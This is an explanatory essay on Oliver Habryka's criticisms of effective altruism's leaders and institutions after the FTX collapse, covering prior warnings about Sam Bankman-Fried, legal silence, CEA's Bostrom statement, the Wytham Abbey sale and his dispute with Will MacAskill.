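# Oliver Habryka's criticism of effective altruism's institutions after FTX

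## Habryka, the institutions he criticises and what he knew about FTX

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for the discussion site LessWrong. He has spent much of his career in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, he became one of the most prominent insiders to criticise EA's leaders. He did so mostly in long comments on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, which he left in March 2025. His best guess, according to his current profile there, is that EA at large is doing the world great harm, with no leadership or accountability in place to fix it, though he still thinks many of its principles are important.

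Much of Habryka's criticism is about reputation management, which he usually calls "PR". This means choosing what to say or do based on how it will make an organisation look. He contrasts this with what he calls epistemic integrity, which means saying what one believes and letting others see one's real reasons, even when doing so has drawbacks.

Habryka knew these institutions from working in them. Around 2015 he worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where he ran the first EA Global, a large conference for the movement, and then headed the staff who turned it into a yearly event drawing thousands of people. For about five years he spent a tenth to a fifth of his time choosing grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, part of a grantmaking body called EA Funds. Since 2019 the EA Forum has run on software he wrote for LessWrong, the hub of the rationalist community, whose members care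 about reasoning well and worried early about risks from AI. That community overlaps heavily with EA, and Habryka heard the gossip in both.

His criticism repeatedly involves three organisations. CEA runs the movement's main conferences, supports local groups and operates the EA Forum. Effective Ventures (EV) was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed CEA, 80,000 Hours (which gives careers advice) and other projects. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of EA and AI safety work in this period. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

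### Bankman-Fried, FTX and the movement

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, came from the EA community. Will MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded CEA, met him in 2013 and persuaded him to take a well-paid job in finance and give the money away, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023). In the autumn of 2017 Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a crypto trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA. Almost all the early staff were effective altruists, and so were the donors who supplied the first capital. He started FTX in the spring of 2019 and left CEA's board sometime that year.

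As an exchange, FTX held its customers' money while they traded. Prosecutors alleged that from 2019 Bankman-Fried spent billions of dollars of that money on Alameda's trading, his own investments, and political and charitable gifts. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, with more than $8 billion in customer funds missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

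Some of the gifts went through the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that started in 2022 under Nick Beckstead, another philosopher from the movement. In less than nine months it gave more than $160 million to EA causes, including $13.9 million to CEA. MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the fund until he resigned during the collapse, as he wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022).

### What Habryka had heard, and what he did about it

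Within days of the bankruptcy, Habryka wrote that many people in what he loosely called EA leadership had told him not to trust Bankman-Fried. Almost everyone he talked to said he should assume that Bankman-Fried was vindictive and lied substantially more, and more strategically, than most people. Most were visibly afraid that Bankman-Fried would trace the stories back to them, and everyone who gave Habryka details asked for confidentiality.

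Habryka says that Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty was widely known, but that nobody he talked to expected large-scale fraud. One can believe that a rich donor lies to his business partners without suspecting that he is spending his customers' deposits. Evidence of a crime should go to the authorities, whereas a bad reputation is mostly a reason to keep one's distance and to stop holding the man up as an example. Habryka's complaint is that EA's leaders had enough reason to distance themselves from Bankman-Fried and did the opposite.

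Habryka's own record is mixed, because he warned some people about Bankman-Fried but kept quiet outside those circles. He sent warning emails, told colleagues to limit their dealings with Bankman-Fried, and cited him when complaining to EA leaders about slipping standards of honesty. When Lightcone was considering community-building work in the Bahamas, where FTX had its headquarters, Habryka gathered his whole team, swore them to secrecy and told them about apparently illegal things he had heard Bankman-Fried had done. He concluded that Lightcone should avoid doing business with Bankman-Fried as far as possible.

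Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, presented Bankman-Fried in an interview as strikingly frugal. Habryka drafted a note asking how Wiblin could tell that story about someone with a private jet and one of the most expensive apartments in the Bahamas, but decided it was too angry to send. He later wished he had sent it. He doubted it would have changed the outcome, but thought it might have led Wiblin to notice that something was wrong. After talking to Max Dalton, then the head of CEA, he softened the accusation, because people in Britain seemed to have known much less than people in the San Francisco Bay Area about how Bankman-Fried lived. Wiblin might therefore not have known, though Habryka still thought that unlikely.

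In a later dispute over whether a colleague should delay publishing allegations about another organisation, Nonlinear, Habryka wrote that intimidation had kept him from sharing his concerns about FTX more widely, and called this "one of the worst mistakes of my career". He also described how people who meant to raise an alarm about Bankman-Fried spoke to him first, were disarmed and did not go ahead, although Bankman-Fried had not answered the substance of their worry. Habryka argued that each request to wait a week, or to show the accused a draft, sounds reasonable, but that together such requests make most people give up. He wants people to share such information much more openly and to trust readers more to revise their views if an accusation turns out false. He admits that false accusations do damage. Sharing would have been especially difficult in the FTX case, because the worst of what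 he had heard was hearsay that he had promised not to repeat.

### The exchange with Yudkowsky

In November 2022 Habryka argued the point privately with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, and then posted the conversation with Yudkowsky's permission. Habryka held that most effective altruists could have done little, but that he and a number of the movement's leaders could have acted. He wrote that FTX had "completely failed my due diligence" and that he had then failed to pass the result on. He and the FTX leadership had friends in common, read the same forums and professed the same ethical philosophy.

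Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He had asked Bankman-Fried a couple of times for a long conversation and never got one, and he had seen FTX as distant people doing a kind of philanthropy that rarely overlapped with his own. He granted that one can always name something somebody could have done, but he wanted to know whether anyone could have acted in a more meaningful sense than he "could have" told the readers of his fiction to buy Bitcoin in 2010.

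In his reply, Habryka granted that Yudkowsky had lacked the relevant information, but said that others had it. He thought they probably could not have stopped FTX from blowing up, but could probably have stopped it from becoming so embedded in EA, with so many people relying on its money and so many places holding up its founder as a model of the movement's values. This is much easier to defend than the claim that someone should have detected the fraud. Professional investors with more access to the company missed the fraud, but people in EA didn't need to see FTX's accounts to decide whether to celebrate its founder.

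When he published the conversation, he marked several places where he had exaggerated. The "pretty clearly illegal things" he had told his team about were all unconfirmed rumours. He shared perhaps 30% of his friends with the FTX leadership, not the 75% he had first written. They had not worked in the same office either, though Caroline Ellison, Alameda's chief executive, had visited a Berkeley coworking space that he sometimes used. The corrections about friends and offices only mean that he was somewhat less close to the leadership socially. The correction about rumours weakens his case more, because his due diligence rested on stories he could not check, and a leader who heard the same stories and discounted them was not obviously ignoring evidence.

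### Who else had been warned

Press reports also support Habryka's account of a widespread reputation. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported part of the story in November 2022. Four months later, TIME supplied names and dates, drawing on documents from the period and seven people familiar with the matter.

Its account begins in April 2018, when four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried with a list of accusations, including gross negligence and misreported numbers. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they had written in preparation. They offered to buy him out, but he refused. The management team then resigned, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees. Around that time and in the months after, Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. At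 least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. By the end of 2018, senior figures were debating by email whether Bankman-Fried should stay on CEA's board, and one of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed the concerns as "rumor".

Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty had therefore reached three of the most influential people in the movement years before the Future Fund made its first grant. TIME's sources also agree with Habryka that this reputation had limits, since none of them had warned of specific crimes or foreseen a fraud on that scale. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill writes of his rage and of falling for a deception. That is consistent with the sources' accounts if he means the theft, but the statement omits that people had told him Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

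TIME's account warrants caution, partly because most of its sources were anonymous. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who was named, is a close friend of Mac Aulay's and had once dated her. Some EA leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics from her time at CEA, which may help explain why they heard her warnings as one side of a quarrel. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions and Karnofsky did not respond, so their side is missing. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* (2023), a former Alameda employee responded to the argument that the early leavers should have known enough, pointing out that people who quit before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper dealings with Alameda.

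Habryka, who had investigated the matter himself, judged the facts and the rough presentation basically correct, though he suspected some exaggeration in Bouscal's quotes. He may well have talked to some of the same people, so his judgement was not fully independent. He said he had learned similar details in early 2022 and had been struck even then that nobody seemed to be acting on them. He was less approving of an earlier TIME article on sexual misconduct in EA, which he thought quite misleading.

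### What the law firm looked for

MacAskill and Beckstead both declined to answer TIME's questions, citing an ongoing independent investigation. EV had commissioned it from the law firm Mintz, whose lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents before finishing in September 2023. That December, Zach Robinson announced for EV in *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV, including employees and trustees, was aware of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023), the former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed that this summary was accurate.

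There is no good reason to doubt the finding, and it agrees with what Habryka had said from the start. But his complaint was never that EV's people knew about the theft, so the finding settles very little of it. It leaves open who at EV had heard that Bankman-Fried was a liar and what they did next. Mintz may have learned a good deal about that, but EV published no further details, saying that doing so could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privilege. Robinson acknowledged that "knowledge of criminal activity isn't the only concern." The finding also does not obviously cover Karnofsky, who was an Open Philanthropy executive.

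Later statements differed only slightly. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) conceded that EV had made mistakes that hurt the community and repeated the Mintz finding. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was satisfied that EV's trustees had acted quickly to protect its assets and resolve conflicts of interest with FTX. That judgement concerns how the trustees looked after the charity, which a board can do well even after misjudging a donor for years.

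### Lightcone's own FTX money

Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, had taken FTX's money too. On 13 May 2024 the FTX bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), according to PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). The claim was for "fraudulent transfer", which does not require the recipient to have been dishonest. Bankruptcy law lets an estate reclaim certain payments that a failed company made before its collapse, so that creditors can share the money. The estate wanted about $4.9 million and complained that CFAR had repeatedly ignored its attempts to make contact, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*.

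A commenter on the EA Forum asked why Habryka, who had written repeatedly about the harm EA may have done through FTX, had not simply returned the FTX money. EV had done so, paying the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

Habryka answered that there was almost nothing left to return. Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and, by the time of the collapse, had spent nearly all of it on its Berkeley offices, LessWrong and a related forum for AI alignment research. The other $1 million was a deposit that FTX had covered during the purchase of a Berkeley hotel. He said this money had never belonged to Lightcone, and that the title company still held it because nobody was left at FTX to collect it. In 2023 he had tried to raise money for repayment, but Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone's other main backer,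 gave barely enough to cover existing debts. He had offered the estate roughly $700,000, most of Lightcone's reserves, and the estate rejected it without a counter-offer. Another commenter calculated that the offer came to about 17.5 cents on the dollar, and argued that Lightcone, unlike FTX's victims, had at least got some use from the money.

He conceded more about the ignored messages. Every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, and he did. He now thought this was "kind of a mistake" and said that a lawyer's advice is generally a bad excuse for immoral behaviour, though he did not feel very guilty about how he had reached the decision. The admission is awkward because he had spent the weeks after the collapse urging EA's leaders not to let legal risk keep them quiet.

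The dates make Habryka's position more awkward, because by his own account he knew of the warning signs in early 2022, and the transfers listed in the complaint run from 3 March to 3 October of that year. He mainly criticises EA's leaders for praising Bankman-Fried, and one can take a man's grants without doing that. But he also told Yudkowsky that EA could have kept so many people from relying on FTX's funding, and Lightcone was among those who relied on it. TIME's evidence independently supports his report of Bankman-Fried's reputation, so none of this makes the report less accurate. It does suggest that acting on such a reputation was harder than he sometimes allows when he criticises others.

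The suit ended in a settlement. In a fundraising appeal in late 2024, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of what FTX gave it and had spent another 15% of that sum on legal fees. Lightcone could not pay for the settlement alone, so Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to AI safety work, and an organisation called SFC put up $1.7 million, partly as an advance on gifts that Lightcone might otherwise have received later. Tallinn had also lent Alameda $110 million worth of cryptocurrency when it was starting out.

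## Public statements, legal caution and control of the EA brand

Habryka followed his lawyers' advice and waited when the FTX estate wrote to Lightcone, but in November 2022 he was arguing against that sort of caution. About a week after the bankruptcy, Shakeel Hashim, then CEA's head of communications, warned EA Forum readers that they would hear much less from EA organisations than they wanted. He said that lawyers would spend years going over the words of anyone even loosely connected with FTX, and that the organisations were overworked and still trying to find out what had happened.

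Habryka replied that EA's leaders were protecting themselves while claiming to protect the movement. He wrote that the legal risk fell mainly on particular people and their employers, "and your organizations are not the movement". He feared that they would agree on a tidy story in private and present it as fact, and he thought the same habit of managing appearances was a main cause of the FTX disaster. If EA had played a part in one of the century's biggest frauds, he argued, its leaders should accept a few hundred hours of legal proceedings to learn from it. He noted that his comment was probably too strong.

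Habryka wanted leaders to comment as individuals, share what they knew and argue about it. He wasn't asking for official statements, which he thought should take many weeks. Some of his reasons were practical. People who had counted on FTX's money needed to remake their plans, and predictions made before the facts came out would be less distorted by hindsight.

An anonymous commenter accused Habryka of describing events to suit his agenda. The commenter argued that the organisations' behaviour looks like the cause of the disaster if it is called a PR game, but like a healthy retreat from the recklessness that others blamed if it is called caution. Habryka admitted the tension, but replied that Bankman-Fried had also been very guarded about his image, and that people are often reckless in what they do while being careful about how they look. He argued that caution about speech is worse than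 other caution because it stops a community from working out together what went wrong. That is a fair distinction, but it doesn't show that a week was too long to wait.

The interests of the organisations and the movement also overlap more than Habryka suggested. CEA ran the conferences and the Forum, so a ruinous lawsuit would have hurt members who had never heard of Alameda. Still, those interests can conflict, and Hashim, who was handling EV's response, was badly placed to decide when they did.

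### What speaking would have cost

Tyler Whitmer gave the fullest defence of the leaders in *The relative silence on FTX/SBF is likely the result of sound legal advice* (2022). He had spent about 16 years at a large law firm, on cases including Enron and Lehman Brothers, and had just lost a promised grant from the FTX Future Fund. He wrote that even a blameless witness has to pay a lawyer by the hour to gather documents and prepare for hostile questions. He added that people confuse what they knew at the time with what they read later, so an honest statement can make it seem that the speaker knew of the fraud months earlier. A careless remark can also involve other people in the legal proceedings, or lead the estate's lawyers to investigate false leads at the creditors' expense.

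Habryka complained that this was a list of costs with no estimate of their size, and supplied one. He guessed that under 10% of the EA leaders who wrote publicly would end up in substantial legal proceedings. Each of those might pay $10,000 in legal fees and lose five days, at five hours a day. The expected cost of speaking is then:

0.1 × $10,000 + 0.1 × 25 hours = $1,000 + 2.5 hours

He thought most leaders would gladly pay that, though he said he was no lawyer and could be totally wrong. Because the formula multiplies a probability by a loss, mistakes in the two inputs compound:

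| Chance of involvement | Loss if involved | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (Habryka's guess) | $10,000 and 25 hours | $1,000 and 2.5 hours |
| 50% | $10,000 and 25 hours | $5,000 and 12.5 hours |
| 10% | $100,000 and 250 hours | $10,000 and 25 hours |
| 50% | $100,000 and 250 hours | $50,000 and 125 hours |

Whitmer thought the original figures were low, though not by a factor of ten. He treated them as a minimum for a witness who faced no liability, and pointed out that an organisation might have far more documents to review. Another lawyer in the discussion, who posted as Jason, estimated the costs for organisations, with low confidence. He thought discovery, the process by which lawyers obtain documents and testimony, might cost an outside organisation $10,000 to $100,000, and CEA or EV about ten times as much. He guessed that a public statement would add 10% to 25% to the legal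 costs of an organisation the estate was already pursuing, or $50,000 to $125,000 on a bill of $500,000. He added another $250,000 for the risk of provoking new lawsuits.

Jason's method is better in one respect, because he asked how much speaking adds to a person's legal costs. Someone who had corresponded with Bankman-Fried for years would probably hear from lawyers even if they posted nothing, so Habryka's 10% includes some costs that silence would not have avoided. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, written by an Open Philanthropy lawyer, called it extremely unlikely that an average reader would get a subpoena soon, but told regular correspondents of Bankman-Fried to assume that their messages would become public. Habryka's estimate is therefore plausible for most of the community. Unfortunately, the people who could have explained EA's dealings with FTX were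 mostly in positions more like those in Jason's examples.

Habryka paid another commenter to look for precedents in the Madoff and Enron cases. The witnesses at the main Enron trial had volunteered, investigated the case, or worked for the company or its auditor, and none resembled a charity that had received a fraudster's money. Jason objected that criminal trials were the wrong place to look. The trustee recovering Madoff's money had filed about 1,000 civil suits. The commenter had asked for one example of a comparable grantee, but Jason instead guessed that 1,000 to 10,000 people and organisations had faced serious demands in those suits.

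They also disagreed about whether openness would help the courts. Habryka offered to bet that FTX's creditors would want people to talk, since accurate information usually leads to accurate beliefs. Whitmer thought statements made outside court, and not under oath, would mostly cause confusion. A third commenter tried to capture the logic of an adversarial system in a formula, which with his own later correction reads:

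judge's odds of guilt = true odds × prosecution's slant × defence's slant

The judge reaches the right answer only when the two sides' slants cancel out, so a defendant who drops his slant while the prosecution keeps its own makes the verdict less accurate. This gives a party to a lawsuit a reason to keep quiet, but it is a much weaker reason for a bystander with relevant facts, and no reason at all on questions that no court would decide, such as why EA's leaders had vouched for Bankman-Fried.

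MacAskill drafted a blog post soon after the collapse, but his lawyer strongly opposed his speaking publicly. About a year and a half later, in *The two podcasts where I discuss FTX are now out*, he wrote that he still felt "pretty clueless" about what the right decisions would have been, and that he had misjudged how long everything would take. Hashim had told people to expect little in the short term, but legal caution justifies a short silence much better than one of eighteen months.

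### The statement on Bostrom's email

In January 2023 Habryka objected to a statement CEA published about the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported that Bostrom had apologised for a message from the mid-1990s in which he called Black people "more stupid" than white people and used a racial slur. Hashim (2023) posted CEA's one-paragraph response, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email*, which began, "Effective altruism is based on the core belief that all people count equally", and condemned Bostrom's words.

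Habryka had a stake in this, since he regarded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as one of the most honest research institutions in the world. But he objected first to the opening sentence. Effective altruists often measure health benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which usually favours saving a younger person over an older one. They also debate whether a being capable of much more happiness or suffering would matter more. Habryka does weigh people about equally, but only because human populations seem to differ very little in the respects that matter morally. He argued that if the evidence had shown otherwise, EA would have faced a real dilemma whatever its foundational commitments, so CEA could not offer such a commitment as reassurance.

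Amber Dawn, a commenter, replied that "people count equally" means that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. A young patient may get priority because she has more years to lose, even though her wellbeing counts the same as anyone else's. Devin Kalish placed this idea in a tradition running from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer and called Habryka's reading "very obtuse". Habryka then argued that because most people give an ape less moral weight than a human, and no sharp line separates humans from their evolutionary ancestors, small genetic differences among living people might also slightly affect their moral weight.

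This is the weakest part of his case. The principle his critics defended gives equal weight to equal interests, so an ape can count for less if it has less at stake.

In its introductory essay, which the statement linked to, CEA also advocated giving equal weight to everyone's interests, wherever and whenever they live. Habryka conceded that if CEA meant only that place and time should make no difference, he would withdraw the objection and instead ask what that had to do with Bostrom.

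His other objections are stronger. He wrote that organisations don't have beliefs, so an individual should have made the statement and taken responsibility for it. He also couldn't tell whether CEA was condemning only Bostrom's old email or his apology as well, and CEA had linked to neither. He suspected that CEA was being deliberately vague to avoid angering either the members who accepted the apology or the outsiders who didn't.

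Eight days after posting the statement, Hashim apologised. He had drafted the paragraph as a quote for journalists and now thought posting it on the Forum was a mistake. He had meant only the original email, and it had not occurred to him that readers might be unsure of this. He was still glad he had said something, as were many members who had written to him. He agreed that CEA and others had worried too much about PR, and said that stating one's beliefs truthfully almost always matters more.

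If Hashim's account is right, Habryka misjudged the motive, but he was right that CEA had given its own community a text written for the press. But his rule about beliefs is too strict. An organisation can commit to welcoming Black people at its events, and members have good reason to want to hear it. CEA had less standing, though, to announce what effective altruism as a whole is based on.

### Who speaks for effective altruism

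Habryka said CEA had been trying to control the meaning of EA for years. In his farewell post of March 2025, he wrote that in 2015, when he worked there, "we frequently and routinely deployed highly adversarial strategies" to control what people understood EA to mean and who got to shape it. He said the targets were often "internet weirdos", his affectionate term for independent thinkers who turned up online. He was partly admitting his own conduct, which makes the claim more credible, but he didn't describe any particular strategy or name anyone it had harmed.

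None of CEA's leaders from that time seems to have answered the charge. The closest thing to a reply is a conversation about CEA's early troubles between Habryka and MacAskill, who was chief executive for part of Habryka's time there. Habryka then made some minor retractions. Both men thought that people MacAskill had hired had probably lied to them, and Habryka came to see MacAskill more as someone others had taken advantage of. The conversation suggests that Habryka had an incomplete view of CEA even while he worked there, but it neither confirms nor refutes the story about adversarial strategies.

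Habryka also wrote that EA has "no formal government". If someone acting in its name annoys enough people, he said, a person at CEA or Open Philanthropy might ask them to stop, and perhaps threaten them over the "Effective Altruism" trademark, which he thought CEA owned. He gave no example of such a threat. He wanted outsiders to understand that anyone can claim to speak for EA, and he opposed developing a party line.

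The two views are compatible, since an organisation can shape a movement's image without any authority over its members, but this makes accountability difficult. In the November 2022 thread, one commenter replied to a complaint about CEA's silence that CEA had been fairly clear in recent years that it did not lead the community, yet two months later CEA declared what the community's core belief was.

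There is also evidence that control was not tight. Hashim wrote that EV's boards left strategy to the head of each project, and that *Asterisk*, a magazine under the same legal umbrella, had published a very critical review of a book by one of EV's own board members. But a Forum user complained to Hashim that CEA's media policy barred ordinary employees from commenting on controversial issues without permission. Habryka favoured a less centralised policy, but he advised people not to talk to journalists, who in his experience twist what they hear. He preferred that people write online themselves, where readers can check a quotation against its context.

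CEA has since expanded its communications team. Emma, a CEA employee who works on the EA brand, wrote that she had been CEA's only full-time communications worker until the team grew to four. This shows that CEA maintains the brand, but it is far from showing that CEA suppresses rivals.

### Wytham Abbey

The argument about reputation became most concrete over Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that EV bought in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and retreats. Open Philanthropy recommended £17.3 million in grants for its purchase, renovation and operation, and expected it to be sold if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives. The Open Philanthropy employee who investigated the grant also sat on EV's board, as she disclosed in *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?*, a Forum discussion from December 2022.

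In 2024 EV announced that it would sell Wytham Abbey. In a comment on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, Habryka argued that the building would either stand empty for years or be sold at a huge loss, and that the real motive for selling was PR. He asked readers to imagine GiveWell, which recommends charities on their cost-effectiveness, dropping its best charity because donors found its sanitation work disgusting. He thought EA should still give its reputation some weight, but should earn a good one by acting with integrity, which for EA means choosing whatever helps people most.

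Other commenters replied that decisions should take reputation into account because a bad one reduces the good one can do. One argued that GiveWell exists to give impartial recommendations and would defeat that purpose by changing them to protect its reputation, whereas a conference venue exists partly to attract people and money. Habryka answered that making decisions for appearances damages people's incentives and thinking in either kind of work.

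Max Daniel, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation, disputed the factual claim. He had counted the money Wytham saved on events that would have happened anyway, the events that happened only because of it, and any improvement in event quality. He found that Wytham's running costs clearly exceeded what Open Philanthropy would pay for those benefits after FTX's collapse, though the project would have comfortably met the earlier standard. PR was among his top ten considerations but not his top three, and it mattered mainly because some organisations might avoid the venue.

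This is strong evidence against Habryka's claim that nobody had based the sale on cost-effectiveness. PR concerns did not decide the matter, but they might have if the figures had been better. Daniel would then have looked harder at the wider PR effects, which he guessed would have been a moderately strong reason against further funding.

Habryka's forecast about the sale itself was fairly accurate. EV completed it in November 2025, for £5.95 million according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026), and acknowledged that this was less than it had paid. The low price does not show that selling was wrong, because keeping the house would also have cost money. One commenter suggested ownership costs of about $750,000 a year. With twenty retreats a year, that would be $37,500 per retreat, compared with perhaps $20,000 to lodge 25 people in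 Oxford for four nights. These very rough figures show how the venue could fail a stricter test.

### Three levels of naivety

Habryka has also said that naive consequentialism, which judges an act by its most visible effects and ignores indirect costs such as lost trust, increased in EA after FTX. A commenter asked how that fitted with his defence of Wytham, since many critics saw the purchase itself as a textbook case. Another commenter tried to reconstruct his view as three positions:

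- The maximally naive person buys a nice venue because EA needs somewhere to hold events.
- The moderately naive person doesn't buy it, because looking frugal and humble is worth more than the events.
- The person who isn't naive buys it after all, because it is more valuable to show that EA will do unpopular things when the direct benefits are clear. Trying to look frugal would also attract people who care about managing impressions.

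Habryka said this captured some of what he meant, but he thought the first position was unstable. Someone who looks only at immediate effects will often lie, because the predictable benefits of a lie outweigh its predictable costs in the moment. Strong norms of honesty can prevent this, but people want reasons to follow norms, and the reasons for honesty depend on the indirect effects that the naive person ignores.

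On this scheme the first and third positions lead to the same purchase, so telling them apart requires knowing how the buyers reasoned. Alexander Berger, who runs Open Philanthropy, later wrote that he had considered the risk to his own institution but missed how an "effective altruist castle" would harm people who had nothing to do with it, which supports the critics. The buyers also kept fairly quiet. In *Reflections on Wytham Abbey*, a Forum member reported learning of the purchase from a tweet, a *New Yorker* article and a Forum thread, and argued that an open announcement would have saved a lot of trouble. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the funding, explained that they had not wanted to create hype. The best argument for the purchase, that it showed a willingness to do unpopular things, does not fit how EV handled it, because an unannounced purchase cannot show that.

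### Appearances after FTX

In October 2023 someone suggested to Habryka that FTX's collapse had taught EA to value honesty more. He replied that this seemed backwards. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had become much more concerned about PR and about "how much they should overall obfuscate or distort", because the collapse had shown how much damage a scandal could do. He acknowledged that some people had moved the other way.

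The first half of that claim has good support. Berger wrote that Wytham had made him want a higher bar for projects that could look wasteful and so hurt the wider community. Habryka said Open Philanthropy staff had told him that they now gave optics more weight in their grants. Hashim's apology over the Bostrom statement is evidence against it, but he worked for CEA and was describing an intention.

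The charge of distortion has much less support. A funder can turn down a project because it looks bad and say so openly, as Berger did when he explained his regret. That may be a poor way to choose projects, but it deceives nobody. To show that Open Philanthropy was obscuring its reasons, Habryka would need cases in which its public explanation differed from the real one. In his most detailed example, Wytham, Daniel explained his reasoning at length, including the role of PR.

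## Leadership and reform after FTX

Habryka made his most personal criticism of an EA leader in March 2023, in a discussion of Lightcone's decision to close its Berkeley offices. A reader asked what was wrong with Will MacAskill as a public intellectual. Habryka replied that in eight years he had seen about a dozen cases in which MacAskill traded away the health of the community, and something like epistemic integrity, for popularity and prestige.

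Some of the cases came from CEA, where Habryka's manager had reported to MacAskill. Habryka said MacAskill had handed his work as chief executive to a colleague, then spent about half a year touring for a book and meeting rich and high-status people. He also said CEA's leaders had made EA Funds their main project because raising money was a simple enough idea to get CEA into Y Combinator, a prestigious programme for start-ups. In his view, Open Philanthropy was already supplying plenty of money, and CEA had only just reorganised around finding talented people. He left when the leaders decided to focus on EA Funds.

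Habryka also criticised MacAskill's books. He thought *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to EA, leaned so heavily on randomised trials that it misled readers about how the movement chose its priorities, and set many of them up for disappointment. One reader replied that they had joined for that version of EA and could no longer find it, though another noted that GiveWell was still growing. Habryka thought *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill's case for caring about distant generations, showed a lack of understanding of the risks from AI. He much preferred *The Precipice*, by MacAskill's Oxford colleague Toby Ord.

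Habryka's most serious charge was that MacAskill was the person most responsible for entangling EA with FTX, because MacAskill had repeatedly endorsed Bankman-Fried in public despite many warnings. Habryka thought this alone should justify "basically expelling him as a leader".

### What Habryka took back

After his conversation with MacAskill about CEA's early troubles, Habryka posted several corrections. He no longer thought it accurate to call MacAskill absent. During the months in question, MacAskill had been working on a merger with Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, and on staffing, fundraising and publicity for his book. MacAskill also told him that CEA had applied to Y Combinator with general community building and picked EA Funds afterwards, which would mean that it did not choose EA Funds to get into the program. Habryka had also believed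 that Open Philanthropy stepped in to dismiss CEA staff, but he now thought Nick Beckstead, then a trustee, had done so largely on his own.

Habryka said he stood by most of the original comment. But the corrections weaken the comment more than that suggests, because they concern events he had seen from inside the organisation and had offered as evidence of MacAskill's motives. However, the corrections rest mostly on MacAskill's own account, and Habryka worded several of them as MacAskill's claims.

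The corrections do not change the FTX charge. TIME's reporting supports the part about warnings, and MacAskill conceded in *A personal statement on FTX* that some of FTX's goodwill came from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting. Commenters there asked whether he had known about the 2018 dispute at Alameda, and why he had acted as a go-between when Bankman-Fried was considering putting up to $15 billion into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. The "most responsible" part is harder to establish, since Beckstead ran the Future Fund and 80,000 Hours featured Bankman-Fried on its website.

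Habryka had also complained that MacAskill never commented on the EA Forum and took no part in debates with other effective altruists. In 2023, MacAskill wrote in *William MacAskill's Shortform* that he was starting to post more. He said he had planned to publish a retrospective on FTX early that year, but the firm running EV's investigation strongly preferred him to wait. That explains his silence about FTX, but Habryka's complaint also covered earlier years.

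### Whether intentions matter

A commenter who apparently knew MacAskill well agreed that he had made several mistakes, but did not believe that status-seeking explained them. In this commenter's experience, MacAskill often found leadership, media work and meetings with important people stressful, and did them out of duty when he would rather have lived like an academic. The commenter thought the real disagreement was over how much EA should value broad appeal versus saying what one thinks even when it looks bad, and that Habryka was at one extreme.

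Habryka answered that people can pursue prestige without enjoying it. He thought they most often do so because it seems useful for some other goal, and that an ethical outlook with no strong objection to slightly deceptive tactics does little to restrain them. MacAskill's sense of duty is therefore compatible with the charge.

Another commenter, posting as Ubuntu, said Habryka's comment read as an accusation of selfishness. Ubuntu said that Habryka had written about book tours and high-status people instead of the promotion of EA's ideas and fundraising, had called a book "misleading" instead of simplified, and had said nothing good about MacAskill. Ubuntu thought many people would find this shockingly unprofessional, especially from one leader about another who was already in trouble.

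Habryka rejected the appeal to professionalism, saying he was a professional and so were the colleagues who talked this way. He said MacAskill was smart and had done many good things for the world, but he would not call him well-intentioned, because he didn't know whether it was true and thought the question a distraction. He said Bankman-Fried was quite plausibly well-intentioned too, and that this should hardly change how the community deals with him. He recommended an essay by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who partly credited Habryka with the idea behind it. Soares argues that most people who exploit a community aren't consciously malicious, so someone who looks only for malice will miss them. They follow their incentives towards whatever the community can give them, while telling themselves stories in which their behaviour is fair.

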